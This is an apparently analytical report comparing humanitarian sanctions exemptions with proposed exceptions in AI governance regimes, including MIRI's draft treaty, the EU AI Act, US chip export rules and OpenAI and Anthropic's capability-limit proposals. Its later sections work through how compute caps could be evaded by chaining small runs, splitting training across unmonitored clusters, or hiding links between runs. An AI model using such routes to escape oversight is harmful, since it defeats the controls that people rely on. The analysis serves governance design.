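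In June 2026 OFAC narrowed another of the 2024 licences, which covers medicine, farm goods and medical devices, by publishing a list of devices that now need individual authorisation. These include oxygen generators, some imaging equipment and freeze-dryers (IANS's *US tightens licensing requirements for certain medical device exports to N. Korea* (2026)). Like the Goods Review List for Iraq, this list restricts trade but lets exporters see in advance which items will need permission. The Quaker organisation had no such list when it planned its work.

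### How much the closed border explains

North Korea has kept its borders largely closed since 2020, and foreign aid workers were still barred in January 2025. The hold therefore cannot explain most of the fall in aid since 2019. Even the American aid workers who wanted Washington to relax its rules acknowledged that North Korea's refusal to admit them was the main barrier to travel.

The hold probably kept out some goods that could otherwise have crossed the border, since UNICEF and the FAO were still seeking exemptions for supplies while their foreign staff were shut out. 38 North lists childhood vaccination among the programmes that the hold put at risk. Vaccination depends on refrigeration equipment, and one of UNICEF's exemptions for that equipment was due to expire on 20 March 2025. Nobody seems to have published a count of what reached North Korea in 2025, so it is impossible to say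 how many shipments the hold stopped.

The hold also did harm unrelated to the border. American financial institutions ask charities to prove that their licences and exemptions are in order before passing on certain large donations or making a loan. A charity whose exemption had lapsed while it waited for an extension could not prove this, and might lose funding even if it had no shipment planned. North Korea tends to admit American aid only for short periods, so if it had reopened the border in late 2025, charities would have had to wait for the committee while the opportunity passed.

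The border was probably the bigger obstacle to deliveries in 2025, while the hold did more to weaken the organisations that were preparing to return. A charity needs permission from both the committee and North Korea, so neither lifting the hold nor opening the border would have been enough on its own.

### The same guidance, with very different results

The committee's June 2023 guidance was in force throughout the episode. The committee approved ten requests in 2024, one in 2025 and at least 19 by early October 2026, counting the 17 extensions, the South Korean hospital and IGNIS. The counts may not be fully comparable, because 38 North does not specify whether its figures for 2024 and 2025 include extensions. Still, unchanged guidance cannot explain such a swing, and neither can a lack of applicants, since requests were pending. The swing is better evidence of the importance of American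 policy than the faster approvals of 2019, which followed both new guidance and a policy review in Washington.

The guidance provides for a faster review of extension requests than of new ones. Yet in 2025 extension requests waited for up to nine months, because any member can still place a hold under the guidance. Clearer instructions would not stop a member that objects to aid for North Korea in general from doing so.

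Even with the guidance, experienced aid workers were still unsure in November 2025 whether Resolution 2664 applied to the North Korea sanctions. The committee had answered that question in June 2023.

A small change to the procedure, keeping existing exemptions in force until the committee decided on their renewal, would have prevented much of the damage because a hold could no longer have made them lapse. Members could still have delayed new projects, and the United States could still have objected to any of the 17 extensions. But it would have had to reject projects it had previously approved instead of letting their exemptions expire.

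## Exceptions for computing and research in proposed AI agreements

No international agreement to limit AI development was in force at the start of December 2026, so nobody has yet needed an exemption from one. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency that year, but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that it needs the support of the United States and China. Several proposals exist, including a full draft treaty, and some European and American rules already make exceptions for research or for small quantities of chips.

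### What an agreement would restrict

Developers train a modern AI model by running specialised chips, often thousands of them for weeks, to adjust the numbers inside the model. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so many proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run needs permission or is illegal. The threshold is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

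An agreement could also restrict stocks of AI chips, since inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a computer program. Some proposals restrict research too, because a better training method produces the same capability with fewer chips.

These limits would affect many people who aren't trying to build more powerful general-purpose AI. University groups train models to study how they learn. Safety researchers need capable models to test, and sometimes have to retrain them. Hospitals and drug companies train models on scans or molecules. Firms that only run existing models for customers (inference) use the same kinds of chips as firms that train new ones. All of them would need some kind of exception, much as aid agencies needed one for pumps and trucks.

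### The draft treaty of November 2025

The most detailed of these proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. They expect this could take decades.

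The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body, run by a Director-General the Council appoints, would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

| Activity | Rule in the draft | Kind of permission |
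|---|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Standing |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report and written approval | Case-by-case |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body authorises a carve-out | Carve-out with oversight |
| Adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model older than the treaty | Banned | None specified |
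| Keeping chips equal to 16 H100s or fewer | No monitoring | Standing |
| Running existing models on a larger cluster | Allowed in a declared and monitored facility | Standing, with monitoring |
| Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery | Allowed | Standing |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to cross the 10²² threshold by accident, and reaching the 10²⁴ threshold with 16 unmonitored chips would be impractical.

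Developers were already exceeding the upper threshold in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without an exception.

The limit on chips would affect some universities. Three ordinary servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, count as a single cluster of 24 chips. A department that owned them would have to declare them and accept monitoring. It might also have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, although it would still own them.

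Only coalition members would have these freedoms. Sales of AI chips within and between member states would have a "presumption of approval", meaning that the technical body would normally approve them, while sales to other countries would have a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues intend this partly as an incentive to join.

### Permission for a medium-sized training run

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on its scans and expects to use 5 × 10²² FLOP, which puts it in the middle band. Under Article IV of the draft:

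1. Before training starts, the hospital's government reports the run to the technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. Staff of the technical body examine the material under supervision, with access logs and safeguards against copying that are meant to protect medical records, among other things.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing.
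4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

This is a case-by-case exemption, like those for aid to North Korea, except that two governments, rather than fifteen, can block it. Article IV gives the inspectors no deadline and does not limit their reasons for withholding approval.

The approved list of techniques is similar to the green list for Iraq. If a researcher invents a harmless method that isn't on the list, nobody can use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body adds it. The researcher could still try it in smaller runs if the research restrictions allowed it.

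### Who could grant a carve-out

The draft lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the technical body's oversight and create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

These are less generous than the standing exception in Resolution 2664, because a presumption makes approval more likely but someone still has to submit a request. The draft also requires written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²², and it doesn't specify whether a carve-out removes that requirement. If it doesn't, the hospital would still need approval from both countries even after the technical body had created a medical carve-out.

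The Director-General could approve a carve-out without a Council vote, and it would stand unless a Council member vetoed it. Article III sets no deadline for a veto. Either the United States or China, acting alone, could apparently strike down a carve-out for medical training, whereas no single government can end Resolution 2664.

Decisions the Council initiates would require consensus. Other member states could be invited to its discussions but would have no vote unless they joined the Council. A French laboratory would therefore depend on a decision on which France might have no vote.

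Even the standing exceptions could change quickly. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of a chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. A university could suddenly lose its freedom to train small models, but it would regain it after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep the tighter rule.

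### Which research would remain free

Limits on computation alone would not hold back AI for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, saved a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth of progress. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

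- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or sharply cut the computation it needs;
- ways to spread training across many places, outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and made it available for review. The ban on prohibited work would also cover funding, teaching and publishing it.

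These restrictions do not cover research on specific applications, as long as it does not advance general abilities. The draft lists medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, among other fields. A chemist using AI to look for a new drug could rely on this standing exception.

But the exception covers only the restrictions on research. If the chemist needed a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, the compute threshold would still apply and the run would need the inspectors' approval. An aid agency in North Korea has the same problem when Resolution 2664 lets it pay a supplier but doesn't let it import the pumps.

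The status of safety research is less clear. Article IV mentions a possible carve-out for safety evaluations, but Article VIII, which governs research, does not include safety among its examples of permitted fields. Researchers would probably be free to study how an existing model works. But a new training method that made models more reliable could also make them more capable, and so might count as restricted. Researchers could ask the technical body for a ruling, and the body could change which research is restricted, subject to a veto by either Council member.

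### Running models that already exist

The most commercially valuable exception would let firms keep running existing models as long as inspectors could verify that the chips were not being used for banned training. If the technical body decided that its methods were not good enough to verify this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues based this permission on the models of August 2025, which they thought were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence research just by being run. They wrote that if models could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training.

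That condition is now closer to being met. AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A new version of the treaty might therefore have to treat a company that uses a model to answer customers' questions differently from one that uses the same model to design its successor. The 2025 draft would already ban the second company's work if it amounted to prohibited research, but inspectors would have to check what the model was doing as well as whether the chips were training a new one.

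### Proposals without a compute threshold

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to implement such a ban.

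The statement bans only superintelligence and sets no limit on FLOP or chips, so it doesn't need to exempt hospitals or universities. But it is hard to tell in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Their treaty needs more exceptions than the statement partly because a FLOP limit also covers harmless models.

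Burnham's plan for the G20, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The plan provides for oversight of AI without limiting computing or how much AI anyone may build, so it creates neither a standing exception nor a case-by-case exemption from such limits. An academic group would need an exception only if the checks and reporting requirements applied to universities as well as frontier companies.

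### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

Both are standing exceptions that depend on the model's purpose and stage of development, not its size. A model that serves only scientific research is outside the act whether its developer used 10²⁰ or 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer later turns it into a commercial product, the research exclusion no longer applies.

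The act also has a compute threshold, but training above it remains legal. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission decides. The act therefore combines standing exceptions for research with case-by-case exemptions from the extra duties for large models.

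The exclusion for work before a product's release is partial. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross the threshold, which may be before the model has finished training.

The AI Act's exclusions would not work unchanged in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. The Act mainly regulates products and their use, so it can exempt most laboratory work. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from creating a dangerous model, and a laboratory could create one for purely scientific reasons. The draft therefore exempts small training runs whatever their purpose, but requires even a hospital to ask permission before starting a larger one.

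### The American exception for small orders of chips

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that extended its licensing of advanced AI chips to exports worldwide. Close allies received broad exceptions, while most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy.

The rule included a standing exception for small orders. A buyer could receive chips with up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year without an export licence, and these chips did not count towards the national limit. Total processing performance measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores 15,824, so the allowance equalled about 1,700 H100s a year. The exception excluded buyers in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, as well as companies headquartered in those countries.

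The Biden administration expected most orders to be below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. But the exception applied regardless of what the chips were for, so a games company could buy as many as a cancer hospital.

MIRI's draft defines its limit for unmonitored chips in the same unit. The American allowance was about 106 times as large, and a buyer could use it again every year. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 1,700 H100s would take about a week to perform the 10²⁴ operations that would take 16 chips two years. The American rule was meant to control where large numbers of chips went, and 1,700 was small for that purpose, but it would be far too many for a treaty that tried to keep unmonitored training below 10²⁴ FLOP.

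The rule also required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone running a copy of the model needs them. Weights that the developer had already published were exempt under another standing exception, this one based on publication instead of quantity.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so there was little time to see whether either exception worked.

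### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss limits based on a model's measured ability instead of FLOP. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. For each token, the model estimates how likely it was, given the text before it. One takes the logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

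log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability of each token), for N tokens

A lower number means better prediction. If the logarithm is natural, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One example milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

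A limit of this kind implicitly makes a standing exception for every weaker model, however many chips its developer used. Pachocki's passage on common limits has no exemption for safety researchers who want to train a model beyond the limit to study it. They would apparently have to develop the new monitoring methods on models within the limit.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that perplexity per token is not comparable between companies. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 120, the one that splits it into 120 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0 and the one that splits it into 160 has 0.75. A common limit on perplexity per token could therefore stop one company's model and exempt an equally capable one.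 Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this particular problem if both companies used the same test passages.

Other reactions were more favourable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) agreed that the industry needed better measures and considered perplexity a good candidate for one.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, asked all frontier companies to accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Permission to pass a limit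 would resemble a case-by-case exemption, but it is unclear who would grant it.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan argued that the aim should be to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, and noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

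Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from the results. Perplexity measures the model before that stage. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore create a standing exception for any amount of reinforcement learning, which a company could use to make its model much more capable. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting reinforcement learning as training, with its own limit of 10²³ FLOP for models older than the treaty.

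Anthropic has also proposed publishing three other measurements: how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses. If an agreement exempted safety research, the figures on computing power could help outsiders check how much a company claimed under the exemption. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents. It would not need their approval before starting a training run, whereas MIRI's draft would require approval from inspectors.

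## Whether standing carve-outs would work for computing and research

Humanitarian carve-outs rely partly on outsiders being able to tell aid from weapons, which they usually can. A customs officer who opens a container of wheat can see that it holds no missile parts, and a visitor can check a year later whether a pump is still at the clinic. An inspector visiting a data centre learns much less, because the same chips can train one model to read hospital scans and another to help design more powerful AI. Engineers who have done the first also have many of the skills needed for the second.

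Money is the part of aid that most resembles computing power. Resolution 2664 allows an aid agency to pay a listed trucking company, even though the money may end up buying fuel or rifles. The Security Council could accept this because the harm grows roughly with the amount diverted. If an armed group takes a tenth of the food in a district, most of the food still reaches people who need it. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would have less room for error, since a single undetected training run might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. A standing exception would therefore be safe only if nobody could do anything very dangerous within its limits, even by abusing it.

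Three older treaty systems, which restrict nerve agents, nuclear material and chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have dealt with a similar problem. All three still let people have small amounts of the restricted substances. None of them covers AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference from their rules and history.

### Nerve agents for research

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the chemicals that most need control, including sarin and other nerve agents. A few have medical uses, and defence laboratories need nerve agents to test masks and antidotes. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore lets states make and keep these chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in quantities the purpose justifies. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one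 tonne a year. Lower limits apply to most individual sites.

| Site | Yearly production limit | International oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The state's "single small-scale facility" | One tonne, the limit for the whole state | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| One further site for protective purposes | 10 kg | The same |
| Other sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg each | The same |
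| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g each | None |

The state itself approves the sites in the first three rows. It must tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them, at least 180 days before a new site opens. Every year it reports what each site made, used and stored, and forecasts production for the year ahead. The annex gives other governments no vote on individual sites. The nearest equivalent to a hold would be a dispute over the "facility agreement" on inspection procedures, which the state and the OPCW must conclude before a new site starts work. They work from a model text, which leaves less to argue about.

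The drafters also limited the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can measure a vessel in minutes, whereas checking a year's output means going through records that the site may have falsified. An AI agreement could similarly limit both the size of a chip cluster and the amount of training, as the treaty drafted at MIRI does.

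The weakest point is the laboratory allowance. A hundred laboratories each making 99 grams a year would produce 9.9 kilograms without declaring any of it, about as much as one inspected site may make. The one-tonne ceiling would still apply, but the OPCW would have to trust the government to add up the undeclared amounts. The allowance excludes protective work, the permitted purpose closest to military use. A hundred grams of nerve agent could still kill many people, so the drafters evidently accepted some risk from laboratories to concentrate on quantities useful to an army.

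Even a requirement to give advance notice can cause too much delay. Both governments normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before one sends the other a Schedule 1 chemical. They may now wait until the time of transfer to give notice if the shipment is 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic use.

The list of chemicals has changed very slowly. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that states first amended the list in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. That was 22 years after the treaty took effect and a year after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, drew attention to a group of poisons missing from the list.

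### A kilogram of plutonium

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. The model agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, entitles a state to exempt small quantities on request. The exempt material may never exceed one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, ten tonnes of natural uranium or twenty tonnes of thorium. These limits apply to the whole country, so dividing the material among a hundred universities does not increase the amount that can be exempt.

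The drafters weighted the one-kilogram limit according to how useful the material would be for a bomb. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium, the calculation depends on its enrichment, the share that consists of the isotope needed for a chain reaction:

- at 20 per cent enrichment or more, counted weight = weight × enrichment;
- below 20 per cent, counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment².

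A kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent therefore counts as 0.9 kilograms, and a kilogram at 5 per cent counts as 0.0125. A state could exempt 80 kilograms at 5 per cent but little more than one kilogram at 90 per cent. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, assumed that an Iraqi bomb would need 15 kilograms of uranium at 93 per cent. That counts as almost 14 kilograms, so the exemption stays far below what a weapon requires.

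The model agreement also provides for safeguards to apply again if a state wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material. Otherwise a state could use exempt material to make its accounts of safeguarded material harder to check.

Iraq's experience showed that these limits still left a risk. According to Albright, an Iraqi laboratory extracted 2.26 grams of plutonium in 1988 from a spent fuel element that was exempt from safeguards. It later separated another 2.7 grams from fuel that Iraq had made and irradiated itself, which violated Iraq's safeguards agreement. The laboratory had run tests on unirradiated fuel from 1983 to 1987, so the exempt element gave its staff practice with spent fuel.

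When the second batch came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told the IAEA that the amount was insignificant. The debate record in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) shows that Germany's representative thought the agency might have been willing to exempt the three grams if Iraq had reported them, but considered the excuse invalid because Iraq had not. France's representative said that the small quantities were irrelevant because other states had to be able to trust Iraq's word.

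A few grams were far too little for a bomb, and Albright found no evidence that Iraq secretly built a larger separation plant. But a quantity limit does not restrict the skills people gain while complying with it. A developer can use small, legal training runs to learn which methods work, then apply them to a large, illegal one.

### An exemption that nobody could check

A second nuclear exception, the Small Quantities Protocol, was available from 1974 to states with little or no nuclear material. It suspended most reporting rules and all inspections. A state that signed did not even have to send the IAEA an initial report of its material (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022, *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*). The agency could not verify that the state qualified, so in effect it agreed to the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's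 eligibility.

In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system. At the time 76 states had such a protocol in force, according to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*. The Board kept the exception but made three changes, which the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out:

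- a state with an existing or planned nuclear facility could no longer use the protocol;
- states had to report their nuclear material at the start and provide early design information for any new facility;
- the IAEA could carry out inspections again.

None of these changes lowered the quantity a state could hold. The Board evidently thought the limit was acceptable as long as someone could check it.

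The Board could require the new text in new protocols, but it could not impose it on states that already had the old one, because both sides must consent to changes in a safeguards agreement. By the end of June 2025, nearly twenty years later, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency no longer draws any conclusion about whether nuclear material in those 13 states has remained in peaceful use. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only in 2024, as the IAEA noted in its summary of that year. In June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, was still urging the remaining states to change or cancel theirs.

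The holdouts mostly have little nuclear material, so the practical danger may be small. A delay this long would be much more serious for AI, because the capability of a permitted run could change within a few years. An AI agreement would need a way to tighten an exception for all members at once.

### Laboratory samples and asthma inhalers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that destroy the ozone layer, combines a standing exception for small uses with case-by-case permission for some larger ones.

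Laboratories may still use the banned substances under a "global laboratory and analytical-use exemption", which the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XXXI/5* traces to the parties' sixth meeting. One reason for the exemption, according to an official summary, *Extension of the Laboratory and Analytical Use Exemption*, is that some American environmental laws require tests of air, water or soil, and a laboratory may need a pure sample of a banned substance to calibrate its equipment. For 2019, the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2021), reported only 4.2 tonnes under the exemption in the United States. Like the nuclear limit, this figure is weighted, in this case by how much ozone each substance can destroy.

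For larger quantities, a government could nominate an "essential use", and a technical panel assessed the nomination before the parties decided. For 2014 the parties authorised 235.05 tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for inhalers in China and 212 tonnes in Russia. A committee can reasonably examine a few requests of that size, but having one examine every bottle a laboratory orders would be pointless.

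The parties to the Montreal Protocol have also changed the laboratory exemption repeatedly. *Decision XXVI/5* extended it until the end of 2021, except for particular uses that four earlier decisions had removed. *Decision XXX/8* then added hydrochlorofluorocarbons, after the technical panel found that laboratories would still need them beyond 2020. Following a further decision by the parties, the EPA proposed removing the 2021 end date from American rules. The parties changed the exemption through collective decisions, so they avoided the country-by-country renegotiation that the IAEA needed for the Small Quantities Protocol.

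A much larger exception, for feedstock, has been harder to monitor. It lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw material for other products, on the premise that the process consumes them entirely. The American environmental group NRDC points to emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making the feedstock HCFC-22. Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23 than expected from countries' reports, a gap that became clear around 2014. The gap gives governments a reason to doubt what the industry reports, though it does not prove that anyone abused the feedstock exception, because HFC-23 is a by-product and not the exempt substance. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had feedstock uses on their agenda in November 2025.

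Scientists found the gap because they could sample the air without a factory's permission. Small training runs leave no comparable trace. A large data centre is detectable from its electricity use and heat, but 16 H100 chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

### One hundred runs of 10²² FLOP

Suppose an AI agreement allows anyone to carry out training runs of up to 10²² FLOP and bans runs above 10²⁴, the two thresholds in MIRI's draft. One hundred runs at the lower limit add up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether they together produce a banned model depends on what passes from one run to another and on how the agreement defines a "run". The following cases are inferences from how training works.

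The cap works if a hundred universities each train their own model from scratch. Together they use 10²⁴ FLOP, but no single model is trained with more than 10²², and training one model does not make the others more capable.

The per-run cap fails if a developer starts each run from the model saved at the end of the previous one. After a hundred legal runs, a single model would have received 10²⁴ FLOP of training. On Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s could finish all hundred runs in two years, and a cluster of that size would escape monitoring.

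A developer who wanted to finish sooner could use a hundred such clusters at once. Each would train a copy of the same model on different data, and the developer would periodically combine the results and send the updated model back to every site. The computing would take about a week, plus time for communication. The model would probably be worse than one trained on a single large cluster, because the copies diverge between updates. The 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The American export rule withdrawn in 2025 would have let an eligible buyer import all of them in one year without a licence.

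Experiments are harder to classify. A company might compare training methods in a hundred separate runs and discard every model. The runs don't produce a banned model, but the company may learn from them how to build a better model with less computation. No way of counting FLOP prevents this, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts some research.

A developer could also use an existing powerful model to write training material for a new one. The new model might then be much more capable than expected for a model trained with 10²² FLOP. An agreement could count the computation used to write the material, but most of the computation behind the older model would have happened years before.

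The best remedy for splitting is to count computation per model, including the computation used for earlier versions and for any models the developer merged to make it. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to models that predate their proposed treaty, to which nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP. Per-model counting would prohibit both the two-year series and the hundred linked clusters but still allow the hundred universities' runs. A national ceiling on small runs, like the one-tonne limit for Schedule 1 chemicals, would be less precise. If a country's ceiling were 10²⁴ FLOP a year, those universities would use it up, and the next hospital would have to wait until the following year even though nobody had built anything dangerous.

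Counting per model still depends on honest records. A developer who hid the link between two runs could present the second as training from scratch, and an inspector would need the saved models or the training logs to show otherwise.

### What a fixed cap allows after three years

Better training methods achieve the same result with less computation, so a fixed cap becomes more generous every year. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

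equivalent computation at the start = cap × gᵗ

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, which makes g 3. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²² FLOP can do what took 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the start, or 27 times as much.

Threefold a year is within the current range of estimates but may be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, taken from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' test results with their training computation and release dates. Its central estimate is about sixfold a year, or ninefold among the most capable models of their time.

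| Yearly improvement | What 10²² FLOP is worth after three years | Time until 10²² is worth 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²² | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |

At the sixfold rate, people using only the standing exception could match the banned runs in less than three years. But the estimate is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, depending on which model families it uses.

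Small runs may also benefit less than large ones from better methods. An earlier estimate found that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to explain this estimate and found that the gain for runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP might have been only twentyfold, or 1.35 times a year. A cap of 10²² FLOP is a million times larger, so the slower rate does not carry over directly. But it suggests that rates measured on the largest models could overstate progress under a low cap.

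The same research found that progress came in jumps. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch from an older design to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A cap could therefore stay safe for several years and then become too high within months. An agreement that restricted research might make such jumps rarer, but it could not rule out a discovery in secret or in a country outside the agreement.

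An agreement that freezes the largest training runs would let capped runs catch up with them, so the better the freeze worked, the more closely governments would have to watch the exception. Without an agreement, capped runs would fall further behind, because training computation for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year.

Governments could reduce the cap each year in line with the estimated improvement in methods. If that estimate were threefold a year, a cap of 10²² FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10²¹ after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁰ after three. A hospital that benefited fully from the new methods would lose nothing, but one whose type of model had not improved would, after three years, have to do the same work with a twenty-seventh of the computation.

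An AI agreement could also weight computing by the efficiency of the training method, much as nuclear safeguards weight uranium by its enrichment. If a new method were three times as efficient as the standard one, a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP using it would count as 1.5 × 10²² and exceed the cap, while a hospital using an older method would keep its full allowance. But efficiency is harder to measure precisely than enrichment because it depends on the task and the scale. Companies would dispute the weights and have a reason to hide their best methods.

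### Who would qualify, and for how much

Resolution 2664 protects a list of organisations, partly because some governments were worried about fake charities. An AI agreement could similarly reserve its exception for universities, hospitals and registered safety researchers. This would achieve little for small training runs, because an accredited university can train a dangerous model as easily as anyone else. A list would also exclude independent researchers and newcomers. Cloud computing companies might turn away any customer whose status took time to check, as banks have done with aid organisations.

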